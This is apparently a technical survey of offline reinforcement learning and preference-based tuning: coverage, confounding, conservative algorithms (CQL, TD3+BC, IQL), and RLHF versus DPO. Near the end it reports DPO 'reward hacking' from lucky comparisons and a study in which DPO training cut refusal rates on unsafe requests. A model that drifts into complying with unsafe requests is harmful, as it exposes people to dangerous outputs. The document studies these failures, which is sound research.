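Even when an analyst has only two candidate value functions for a policy and knows that one is correct, it is hard to tell which. In the example below, treatment leaves half of patients stable and half relapsed at the second visit. Stable patients then score 1 and relapsed patients score 0. There is no discounting, and the log contains equal numbers of first and second visits.

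| | Correct function | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value at first visit | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Value at second visit, stable | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Value at second visit, relapsed | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error against single outcomes | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Mean squared error against group averages | 0 | 0.065 |

The natural test compares each of a candidate function's values with the recorded reward plus the candidate's value for the next state. The correct function scores worse than an incorrect one because its first-visit value of 0.5 always differs from that sum by 0.5. Averaging the differences over similar patients before squaring removes this penalty for random variation.

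When there are huge numbers of states, few patients share one, so the analyst needs another way to group them. The batch value-function tournament (BVFT), from *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, takes two candidate value functions, rounds their values to a grid, and groups all state-action pairs that have the same two rounded values. With values from 0 to 1 and a grid of 0.1, that makes about 100 groups, however many states there are. Each candidate's loss is the gap between its values and the group averages. With more than two candidates, BVFT compares every pair and picks the candidate whose worst loss is smallest.

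*Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies BVFT to tuning. If the correct function is among the candidates and the data has unlimited records that include every state-action pair, only the correct function has a loss of zero. With limited records, BVFT needs its own coverage condition. It treats the members of a group as interchangeable, which amounts to imagining a clinic where each patient's next state is that of a random member of the group. The data must cover the states the policy would reach in that imaginary clinic, for every grouping the tournament uses. This condition is even harder to check than ordinary coverage, but Foster and colleagues' lower bound showed that ordinary coverage isn't enough. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proposes a selector that requires weaker coverage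 but depends on the functions the analyst uses to estimate each candidate's error.

LSTD-Tournament, the selector from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, multiplies each candidate's error by the value of every candidate in turn instead of squaring it, averages over the data, and uses the largest result as the loss. Chance variation averages out, so the correct function in the table scores 0 and the rival scores 0.04. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε, compared with 1/ε⁴ for BVFT. LSTD-Tournament's coverage condition requires a certain matrix to be safely invertible, and Jiang and Xie say theorists understand this condition poorly when the data comes from a different policy.

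Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the selectors on a simulated hopping robot, using 3,200 recorded steps and 15 candidate simulators with different gravity or noise. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. BVFT mostly matched the natural test that fails in the table. This can happen when there is too little data to form useful groups, because the average of a group with one record is that record. Most selectors got worse when the researchers replaced data from the policy under evaluation with data from a very different one. The selectors therefore need coverage too, and can't certify that it holds.

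### A cause missing from the records

As with the unrecorded allergies, a dataset can look well covered when it isn't. Suppose doctors treat patients who look sicker, but don't record how patients look:

| How the patient looked | Patients | Share treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 5,000 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Healthier | 5,000 | 20% | 90% | 80% |

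Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points for everyone. But in the log, 58% of treated patients recovered, compared with 72% of untreated patients, because most treated patients were sicker to begin with. The patient's appearance is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome.

Half the patients in the log went untreated, so "never treat" appears to have a coverage coefficient of 2. The real coefficient is 5, because untreated patients who looked sicker make up 10% of the log but would make up 50% of patients if no one were treated. The estimated recovery rate without treatment is 72%, and with 5,000 records for each option, the margin is only about 2 points. A pessimistic method therefore selects "never treat", with a lower bound of 70% on recovery. The true rate under that policy is 60%, compared with 65% under the doctors. Relative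 pessimism fails too, because its set of scenarios doesn't include the true one. Held-out records from the same clinic would seem to confirm the 72% estimate.

Sensitivity analysis, which Steier recommends here, gives a range of values for an assumed strength of confounding. One version assumes that a hidden cause can multiply or divide a patient's odds of treatment by at most Γ. The recorded odds in this log are even, so each treated patient normally stands for two patients. If Γ is 4, a treated patient could stand for anywhere from 1.25 to 5. The upper limit on recovery comes from giving the largest weights to patients who recovered, and the lower limit from giving them to those who didn't, while keeping the average weight at 2. Leaving out sampling error, the ranges are:

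| Γ | Recovery if everyone is treated | Recovery if nobody is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 58% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 48–65% | 65–77% |
| 4 | 36–74% | 45–83% |

The apparent advantage of never treating is secure only if Γ is below 1.5. In this clinic Γ is 4, and the ranges contain the true rates of 70% and 60% but don't show which policy is better. Neither lower limit reaches the doctors' 65%. Steier suggests that deploying a new policy may be justified when its lower limit clearly exceeds the value of current practice, so an analyst following that rule would keep the doctors' policy.

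Γ can't be determined from the records, so the analyst has to judge it from knowledge of how the doctors decide. The possible distortion also multiplies over visits. If Γ is 1.5 and the recorded odds are even at each of ten visits, the weight on a patient's whole history could be too low by a factor of about nine. Steier also describes methods that use proxies for the hidden cause, which here might include a nurse's note on how ill the patient seemed. These methods can give valid ranges under further assumptions about how the proxy relates to that cause.

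## How do conservative methods fare on real offline datasets?

The lower bounds that pessimism relies on are hard to calculate for neural networks, so practical algorithms use simpler substitutes. Researchers mostly test these algorithms on logs from simulated robots, because the surest way to score a learned policy is to run it, which is rarely possible with patients.

### Learning from another agent's log

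Early experiments showed how badly ordinary methods can do without caution. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used DDPG to make a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, move forward without falling. DDPG is an online algorithm that trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two DDPG agents at the same time on the same million steps of experience, but only one agent chose the actions. The other did far worse in every trial. Both could overrate unfamiliar actions, but only the acting agent could correct its estimates by trying those actions. When the researchers trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, it soon began to prefer actions the expert hadn't taken, and its value estimates diverged. They called this problem extrapolation error.

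Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) trains a model to propose actions like those in the log, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or beat the logged behaviour in every test, although plain imitation did better on the expert's log. In theory, a simple version that uses only recorded actions always does at least as well as the behaviour policy, provided the log contains complete runs and each action has a fixed result, so that one record is enough to learn its result. Patients respond differently to the same drug, so this guarantee doesn't apply in a clinic.

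*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported similar failures on Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the log.

### Lowering the values of rare actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training of the value function. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) minimizes

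α × (average value of the policy's actions − average value of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared error on the data,

where the error is the gap between a value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In a one-visit problem with a separate value for each treatment, the solution is

estimated value = recorded average − α × (density ratio − 1).

The clinic's mixed policy had density ratios of 1.5 for A and 10 for C. If α is 0.1, CQL lowers A's estimated value by 0.05 and C's by 0.9. It raises B's by 0.1 because the policy never uses B. The policy's average estimated value falls by 0.135, which is α times its chi-squared divergence from the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α puts the policy's estimated value below its true value, though CQL may still overestimate some actions, as it does B here.

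With a fixed α, CQL's caution doesn't depend on the number of records. With α at 0.1, the value of "always C" falls by 9.9 whether 100 patients or a million received C. The α that the theorem requires shrinks as the log grows, but it depends on constants the analyst doesn't know. A fixed α still discourages large density ratios when the log is huge, which helps to limit harms the reward doesn't measure. But the penalty compares policies one decision at a time, as the KL penalty did in the diabetes simulator.

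The theorem also assumes that doctors used every treatment at least occasionally. If each treatment had a separate value, the value of the untried treatment D could fall without limit. A neural network ties D's value to those of similar treatments, so how far D's value falls depends on the network. Liu, Snyder and Wei's guarantee for CQL allows general function classes, but only under conditions such as completeness and a value gap.

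### Adding imitation

TD3+BC takes an online algorithm called TD3 and adds a term for imitating the data ("behaviour cloning"). Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to maximize the average of

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where Q is the estimated value, π(s) is the policy's action and a is the recorded one. They set λ to 2.5 divided by the average size of the estimated values, so that the scale of the reward doesn't affect the balance. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, and the estimated value rises by 10% of its average size for each unit of action. The policy then moves 0.125 away from the recorded action. It moves that far whether the log holds a thousand records or a billion, and if the estimated slope is ten times too steep, it moves ten times as far.

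TD3+BC provides no lower bound on the policy's value and doesn't measure coverage. TD3 trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, but both networks can overrate the same unfamiliar action. Squared distance can also be a poor measure of how similar two actions are. If half the doctors gave nothing and half gave 10 mg, the imitation term pulls the policy towards 5 mg, which no patient received. Fujimoto and Gu acknowledge that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one distance measure over another.

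### Using only recorded actions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never evaluates unrecorded actions during training. IQL estimates how good the better recorded actions are in each state using an expectile, a statistic like an average except that values above it count more than values below it. A setting τ controls how much more.

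Suppose 90% of patients got treatment A, worth 0.5, and 10% got treatment B, worth 1. With τ at 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary average, 0.55. It rises to 0.75 at τ = 0.9 and 0.96 at τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the value of the best recorded treatment, but training becomes harder.

IQL then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β × its advantage over the expectile). In this example, B's share of prescriptions rises from 10% to 33% when β is 3, and to 94% when β is 10.

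IQL does not protect against lucky results, because its theory assumes that the estimated values are correct. If B's value of 1 comes from a single lucky patient, a τ near 1 leads to the same mistake as picking the treatment with the highest average. Averaging over next states helps only if the log has several records of similar cases. The final policy can also choose unrecorded actions, because Kostrikov and colleagues represent it as a bell curve around one action. If the curve is fitted to doses of 0 and 10 mg, its centre lies somewhere between them.

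### Scores on simulated tasks

D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks with fixed datasets, became the standard benchmark for these methods. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The results below are our averages, over the tasks in each group, of the scores Kostrikov and colleagues reported.

| Tasks | Imitating all runs | Imitating the best tenth | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
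| Walking and running (9) | 52 | 74 | 75 | 78 | 77 |
| Ant in a maze (6) | 17 | 22 | 27 | 51 | 63 |
| Kitchen tasks (3) | 52 | – | – | 48 | 53 |
| Robotic hand (8) | 13 | – | – | 12 | 15 |

On the walking and running tasks, imitating the best tenth of the runs does almost as well as any conservative method. The maze logs contain few or no complete, near-optimal runs, so a policy has to combine parts of different runs, and IQL and CQL have a large advantage over imitation. In the kitchen and hand tasks, imitation is about as good as IQL or CQL.

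Dataset versions and implementation details can skew such comparisons. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that some earlier papers mixed scores from two versions of the datasets. When Fujimoto and Gu removed several implementation changes from CQL, such as a period of pure imitation at the start of training, its scores dropped sharply on many tasks. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that CQL's developers chose those changes with the benchmark in mind.

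### More data and longer runs

Adding data can make value estimates worse. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) estimated the values of known policies on six simulated tasks. It used features from networks already trained on the same task, which should have made the problem easier. With a million steps from the policy under evaluation, fitted value estimation worked well on a simulated walking robot. Adding records of random behaviour increased the error.

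Adding two million random steps to the original million would leave the policy's coverage coefficient at no more than 3, so poor coverage is unlikely to explain the growing error. The features probably weren't complete, so each round of fitting could magnify the previous round's error, as in the earlier example with new and long-term patients. Wang and colleagues tested value estimation without pessimism, but the guarantees for pessimistic methods usually require completeness too.

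*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that turning value estimates into a policy, and the policy's behaviour in new states, often limit performance more than the estimates themselves do. It recommends moving actions directly towards higher estimated values, as TD3+BC does, and using the value function to adjust the policy during deployment. Both make more use of the value function, so they depend more on its accuracy.

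*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested whether much larger datasets solve these problems, using up to 1,000 times as much data as usual on difficult tasks that no earlier method had solved. Many existing methods stopped improving well below the best possible score. The study traced this mainly to the length of the tasks. In a task with 1,000 steps, a method that looks one step ahead may have to pass an estimate back 1,000 times, with a chance of error each time. Adding up the recorded rewards over 50 steps before using an estimate reduces that to 20. Shortening the horizon in ways like this substantially improved results.

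But shortening the horizon can remove information the decision depends on. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some problems no algorithm can make a shorter horizon safe. For instance, an analyst who cuts patients' histories into segments of five visits can't learn that a drug damages the kidneys after 20 courses in a row.

Using several recorded steps at once also pulls the estimates towards the value of the behaviour policy, since that policy chose those steps. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use this effect to keep estimates conservative. Their method needs less explicit pessimism, is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy, and consistently outperformed one-step methods on D4RL.

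### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

A high benchmark score doesn't show that an algorithm learned from the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, and many of those trained on wrong rewards still behaved well.

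The table shows the average number of steps the hopper lasted before falling, out of a maximum of 1,000. ATAC is the relative pessimism method from Cheng and colleagues. The "medium" log comes from one mediocre policy, whose runs averaged 457 steps, and the "mixed" log comes from many policies, whose runs averaged 197. For the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the log. The last column shows the effect of that deletion alone.

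| Log | Method | True reward | All zeros | Random | Negated | True reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| Medium | CQL | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 | 504 |
| Medium | IQL | 571 | 539 | 595 | 631 | 446 |
| Mixed | ATAC | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | CQL | 802 | 25 | 218 | 154 | 116 |
| Mixed | IQL | 599 | 223 | 22 | 88 | 101 |

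Under the negated reward, the hopper loses points for every step it stays up, so it should learn to fall as soon as possible. But with the falls deleted, falling leads to states the log doesn't contain, and ATAC can assign those a very low value. Its lower limit was twice the worst total that any run could earn. If the hopper loses 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, staying up forever is worth −100, while an unfamiliar state can be valued as low as −200, so staying up is the better choice.

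Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Their proof starts from the fact that a sufficiently pessimistic method does well under any reward that agrees with the log on recorded actions, whatever it assigns to unrecorded ones. One such reward charges a fine λ for every unrecorded action. Suppose the stated rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the method's average reward after fines is within 0.05 of that of any policy that stays in the data. Such a policy pays no fines and earns at least 0, while the learned policy earns at most 1 before fines. Therefore

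1 − λ × (share of time outside the data) ≥ −0.05.

With λ at 20, the learned policy spends at most about 5% of its time outside the data.

Staying inside the data isn't enough for good performance, since a hopper could survive by standing still. But in the medium log, a run's score was almost proportional to its length. The hopper moved forward at a similar speed in nearly every run, so a policy that stayed close to those runs without falling also moved forward. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias, meaning that every policy that stays within the data and does well on the stated reward also does well on the true one. Pessimism can therefore succeed if either the reward is correct or the data has this bias.

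The effect disappears when the data includes many ways to survive. In the datasets for halfcheetah, a running robot, every run lasts 1,000 steps no matter how well the robot runs. On a dataset that mixed mediocre and expert halfcheetah runs, CQL scored 75 with the true reward and 42 with the negated one. More varied data can therefore make a policy more sensitive to errors in the reward, even though it raises the best performance possible with a correct reward.

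How a dataset records the end of each run also matters. Li and colleagues tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a goal, such as opening a door. They marked successful runs as ending permanently at the goal and failed runs as running out of time. Agents trained with wrong rewards often did at least as well as imitation. In the original version of these tasks, every run lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and Li and colleagues note that such data generally has no positive bias.

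The same mechanism could harm patients. Suppose a hospital's records stop when a patient recovers and goes home, and the analyst doesn't mark recovery as a good ending. The data then don't cover being at home, so a pessimistic policy may prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital. Li and colleagues warn that a bias like this can lead to bad behaviour even with the right reward, and that relabelling the rewards won't easily remove social biases in the data.

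Another experiment tested whether safe data is enough to produce a safe policy. Every step that broke a safety rule was deleted from 16 simulated driving and navigation datasets, and ATAC was trained on the rest without any information about the rules. It stayed within the safety limit on nine datasets, one of them right at the limit. The best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset, which had access to the rule violations, stayed within the limit on seven. But on two datasets where a car drives in circles, ATAC's violations were more than five times the limit.

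In all these experiments, people supplied information missing from the wrong rewards by choosing which policies to record, when a run should end and which steps to delete. Li and colleagues also chose each method's settings by running trained policies and measuring their true performance, which an analyst with only a log couldn't do.

A survival instinct can protect against a harm that the reward leaves out if the harm occurs only outside the data. If the harm appears rarely in the data, a policy can still make it common, as in the earlier example of liver damage from treatment B.

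### What the log leaves out

Conservative methods can't make up for good actions missing from the log, whether they use penalties or imitation. Fujimoto and Gu measured scores of about 11 for both CQL and TD3+BC on a log of random hopper movements. The same methods scored about 111 and 112 on an expert's log.

Missing bad actions cause a different problem, because the log then has no evidence that they are bad. Deleting the falls from the mixed hopper log shortened CQL's runs from 802 steps to 116, even with the true reward, while ATAC's runs still lasted the full 1,000. Li and colleagues suggest that value estimates may become less stable when no run has a definite end, so the lack of bad examples may not be the only cause. Hospitals can't give patients overdoses to complete a dataset, so a policy trained on their records has to avoid overdoses because they are unfamiliar, and no one can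 tell from the records whether it will.

Even a log with many good and bad actions may lack situations that a policy meets in use. Suppose a clinic that has only treated adults begins to admit children. CQL, TD3+BC and IQL all train on recorded states, so their penalties and imitation terms never apply to a child, but the policy will still recommend a dose. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that CQL's policy may meet unfamiliar states when deployed. The survival guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new patients start in the same kinds of states as those in the log and respond to treatment in the same way.

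Unfamiliar states may also arise from small differences within a task. Fujimoto and Gu ran each trained policy ten times and found that, for every offline method they tested, the worst run often scored far below the average. Policies trained online by TD3 were much more consistent. TD3+BC always chooses the same action in the same state, so random choices can't explain its bad runs. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies drifted into states missing from the log and handled them badly.

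## How much coverage do RLHF and DPO need?

Even when a whole response counts as one action, a language model can write responses that nobody has judged. The two standard ways to train on human preferences are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). They have the same objective but need different amounts of coverage.

### From pairs to a policy

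The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of choices between two responses to a prompt, gives every response y a hidden reward r(y) and assumes that

probability that y beats y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred 88% of the time. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so comparing pairs of responses can show only differences in reward.

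The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r] − β × KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio π/π_ref under the tuned policy, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

RLHF does this in two stages. First, engineers fit a reward model r̂ to the pairs. Then the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score minus the penalty. If the optimization succeeds, the result is

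π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, and their estimated rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the better response rises to 73%. With β = 0.1, it rises above 99.99%.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal:

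r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The term with Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO therefore adjusts the policy directly, to minimize the average over all pairs of

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is called the policy's implicit reward. DPO is cheaper than RLHF because it needs no separate reward model and no new responses.

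Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that neither RLHF nor DPO is pessimistic, because both treat the estimated reward as exact.

### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers often call RLHF online and DPO offline, but "online" can mean several things:

- The language model writes new responses and a fixed reward model scores them, as in the second stage of RLHF.
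- People, or an AI judge standing in for them, compare new responses, and the results join the dataset.
- The system acts in the world and someone records what happens, as when a clinic tries a treatment.

Only new comparisons and new outcomes add information about reward. A fixed reward model that overrates a response will keep overrating it no matter how many times the language model writes it. New responses without new judgments are still useful for measuring the KL penalty, which is an average over what the tuned model writes. Some hybrid methods use them only for this.

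### Every policy, or every nearby policy

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference model never writes the third. The table shows this example with β = 1 and true rewards of 1 and 0 for the first two responses.

| Response | Reference model | Best policy | A policy DPO's loss allows |
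|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| Second | 50% | 27% | 24% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With the best policy's Z, the last policy's implicit rewards are 0.9 and −0.1. Both are too low by 0.1, a mean squared error of only 0.01 on the data. Their difference is exactly right, so the DPO loss equals the best policy's. But the last policy puts a tenth of its probability on a response that appears in no pair and could be terrible. The reference model gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity.

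RLHF can't make this mistake, because its formula multiplies the reference probability of 0% by a finite number. If the reference model writes the third response one time in a million, the protection depends on β. With reward scores between −1 and 1, RLHF can make a response at most e^(2/β) times as likely, which is about 7 times for β = 1 and about 485 million times for β = 0.1. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for β in DPO.

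In general, if the scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference model. Let C_ball be the largest density ratio of any policy within that distance, C_all the largest of any policy at all, and ε the mean squared error of the explicit or implicit reward on the data. The shortfall in the penalized objective is then at most about

DPO: C_all × √ε
RLHF: C_ball × √ε

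C_ball is never larger than C_all, but it can still be huge, because the log ratio can have a modest average even when the ratio is enormous on a few responses. Song and colleagues conjecture that covering one good policy isn't enough for RLHF. They acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. In practice, engineers usually clip or normalize the scores.

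In Song and colleagues' proof, RLHF does better than DPO because its scores are bounded and its penalty applies to whatever the tuned model writes, while DPO's loss involves only the responses in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, instead credits this separation to exploration, because online methods can find good responses the data lacks. But the reward model in the proof is fixed, so RLHF learns nothing new about which responses are good.

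These results assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of any purely offline method, and this bound depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the responses.

### Responses nobody compared

The three-response example shows that DPO's loss allows a bad policy, but training might never reach it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, say it is unclear whether DPO could output such a policy. Pan and colleagues prove a seemingly opposite result, that a training step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that appears in no pair. They warn that DPO therefore has no signal to make the best response more likely if it was never compared with another.

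The proof treats each response's log ratio as a separate quantity, so nothing learned about one response carries over to another. It also leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. In a real network, the log ratios depend on shared parameters, so widening the gap between two of them changes others as well.

Shifting probability to responses outside the data can be useful. Suppose three responses contain zero, one and two correct citations, each correct citation adds 1 to the reward, and the reference model writes each response a third of the time. People have compared only the first two. If the log ratio of the policy to the reference model is linear in the number of citations, DPO with β = 1 gives the three responses probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data become less likely, as they should, because the third is better.

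Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. The 10,000 comparisons involved only the first 50 responses, but both RLHF and DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. In another simulation, the 500 responses had unrelated rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO still raised the probability of the uncovered responses, even though the data contained no information about their rewards.

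Putting good responses in the data is a safer way to promote them. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on versions of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. They scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares its answers with those of a strong model. Its win rate was 12.7% before training. When the worst available response was always the rejected one, improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" quality raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the best response was always the preferred one, varying the quality of the rejected response changed the win rate by only about 3 points.

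### When the policy can't express the reward

All-policy coverage can also be insufficient. Song and colleagues show that it is enough for DPO if the implicit reward is accurate on the data, but this condition can fail because a network with limited flexibility may be unable to represent the true reward.

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and one parameter, θ. The best, second-best and worst responses have probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0 and produces each response a third of the time, so no policy's density ratio relative to it can exceed 3. But any change in θ that makes the best response more likely makes the second-best less likely.

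Suppose nearly all the pairs compare the second-best response with the worst. The second-best wins 73% of the time, and DPO can match that rate only by raising θ, which makes the best response less likely. The table shows the outcome for β = 1 and unlimited data.

| Response | True reward | Reference model | DPO, nearly all pairs second-best against worst | DPO, all pairs equally common | RLHF with an accurate reward model |
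|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% | 48% | 66% |
| Second-best | 2 | 33% | 67% | 21% | 9% |
| Worst | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% | 25% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.17 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the model worse than it was before training, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions doesn't help. Gopalan and colleagues prove this for large β, where the changes are smaller but go in the same direction. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model can rate each response separately. But real reward models are networks too, and may also be unable to represent the true reward.

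Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction for each response in the data, so the policy no longer has to fit every comparison by itself. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. AuxDPO raised accuracy from 25% to 39%, while DPO raised it to 27%.

### One lucky comparison

With limited data, DPO can go wrong even if the policy can express the reward. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response that appears in very few pairs wins by chance, and training makes it much more likely. In Type II, a good response that appears in very few pairs loses by chance, and training makes it less likely, even if the initial model correctly favoured it.

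Suppose a dataset has N pairs, and each has a 1-in-N chance of containing a certain poor response. The chance that exactly one pair contains it is at least 37%. If its reward is 1 lower than that of the response it is paired with, it wins that comparison 27% of the time. So in about 10% of such datasets, however large, the poor response has won its only comparison. DPO's loss then keeps falling as that response becomes more likely, because no other pair contains it.

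Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, in some problems with three options and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO and several of its variants fall short of the best available policy by more than 0.15 with about this probability. In these problems, the best options make up over half of the data, and the best policy is close to the initial model in KL divergence. For Type II, the shortfall is more than 0.1. Chi-squared preference optimization also fails in these problems at some penalty strengths. Its guarantee assumes that the initial model produced the data, which isn't the case here.

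Their remedy for Type I, called POWER, needs only single-policy coverage. It assumes the lowest rewards that still fit the comparisons reasonably well and picks the policy that does best under them. It replaces the KL penalty with a term favouring policies that spread their probability widely. In practice, its loss is like DPO's, but it divides log probabilities by response length and adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses.

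POWER doesn't address Type II, and in Rashidinejad and Tian's example it loses more than 0.2. In theory, relative pessimism with the initial model as the reference policy would help, since one lost comparison can't rule out that the initial model was right. Rashidinejad and Tian instead let the preference labels change during training. Each label moves towards the value at which the current model would stop changing. For frequently compared responses, the model learns the observed win rate before the label reaches that value. For rarely compared responses, the label reaches it before the model has changed much, so any mistakes the initial model made about them remain.

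The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, for models based on Llama-3-8B. HelpSteer2 is a smaller preference dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

| Prompts | Source of responses | Initial model | DPO | POWER | POWER with changing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Existing dataset | 8.0 | 18.5 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Existing dataset | 4.8 | 22.5 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
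| HelpSteer2 | The initial model | 33.4 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback | The initial model | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

The largest gain over DPO, 13 points, came on the smaller dataset with responses that the initial model hadn't generated. In the same setting, the gain was 11.5 points on Arena-Hard, another test scored by an AI judge. Rashidinejad and Tian expected bigger gains with such responses, but on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval gains were about 5 points with or without them.

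Barla and colleagues propose a different pessimistic method, PEPO. It splits the dataset into parts, trains a DPO-like policy on each, and gives every response the lowest of the resulting probabilities, after some rescaling. A lucky win appears in only one part, so the policies trained on the other parts can keep that response's probability low. PEPO needs only single-policy coverage when every response has its own parameter, and it doesn't require knowledge of how the data was generated. Other pessimistic versions of DPO assume access to the source of the responses or to a model that the data covers well. Such access is often unrealistic. For example, some responses in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, whose exact probabilities outsiders can't see.

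### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of two responses changes. If the preferred response falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 1%, the loss decreases, although 29 percentage points of probability have gone to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but the preferred responses become less likely on average.

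In the first test, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. Training OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt lowered the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 65% to 44%. Both drops are the largest during training, averaged over ten runs.

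If each word had its own parameter, training on one pair would always make the preferred word more likely. In a language model, words with related meanings have similar internal vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model places "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a scale of agreement, and that training can only shift the model along this scale. To favour "No" over "Never", it has to shift towards agreement:

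| Word | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 0.4% |
| No | 85% | 24% |
| Yes | 5% | 76% |

Here training has multiplied each probability by e^(2 × position) and rescaled the results. The loss has improved because "No" went from 8.5 to 63 times as likely as "Never", but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues found the same effect when training models to refuse unsafe requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and had each model write two responses to each. A judge model labelled the responses as refusals or not, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts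 on held-out prompts.

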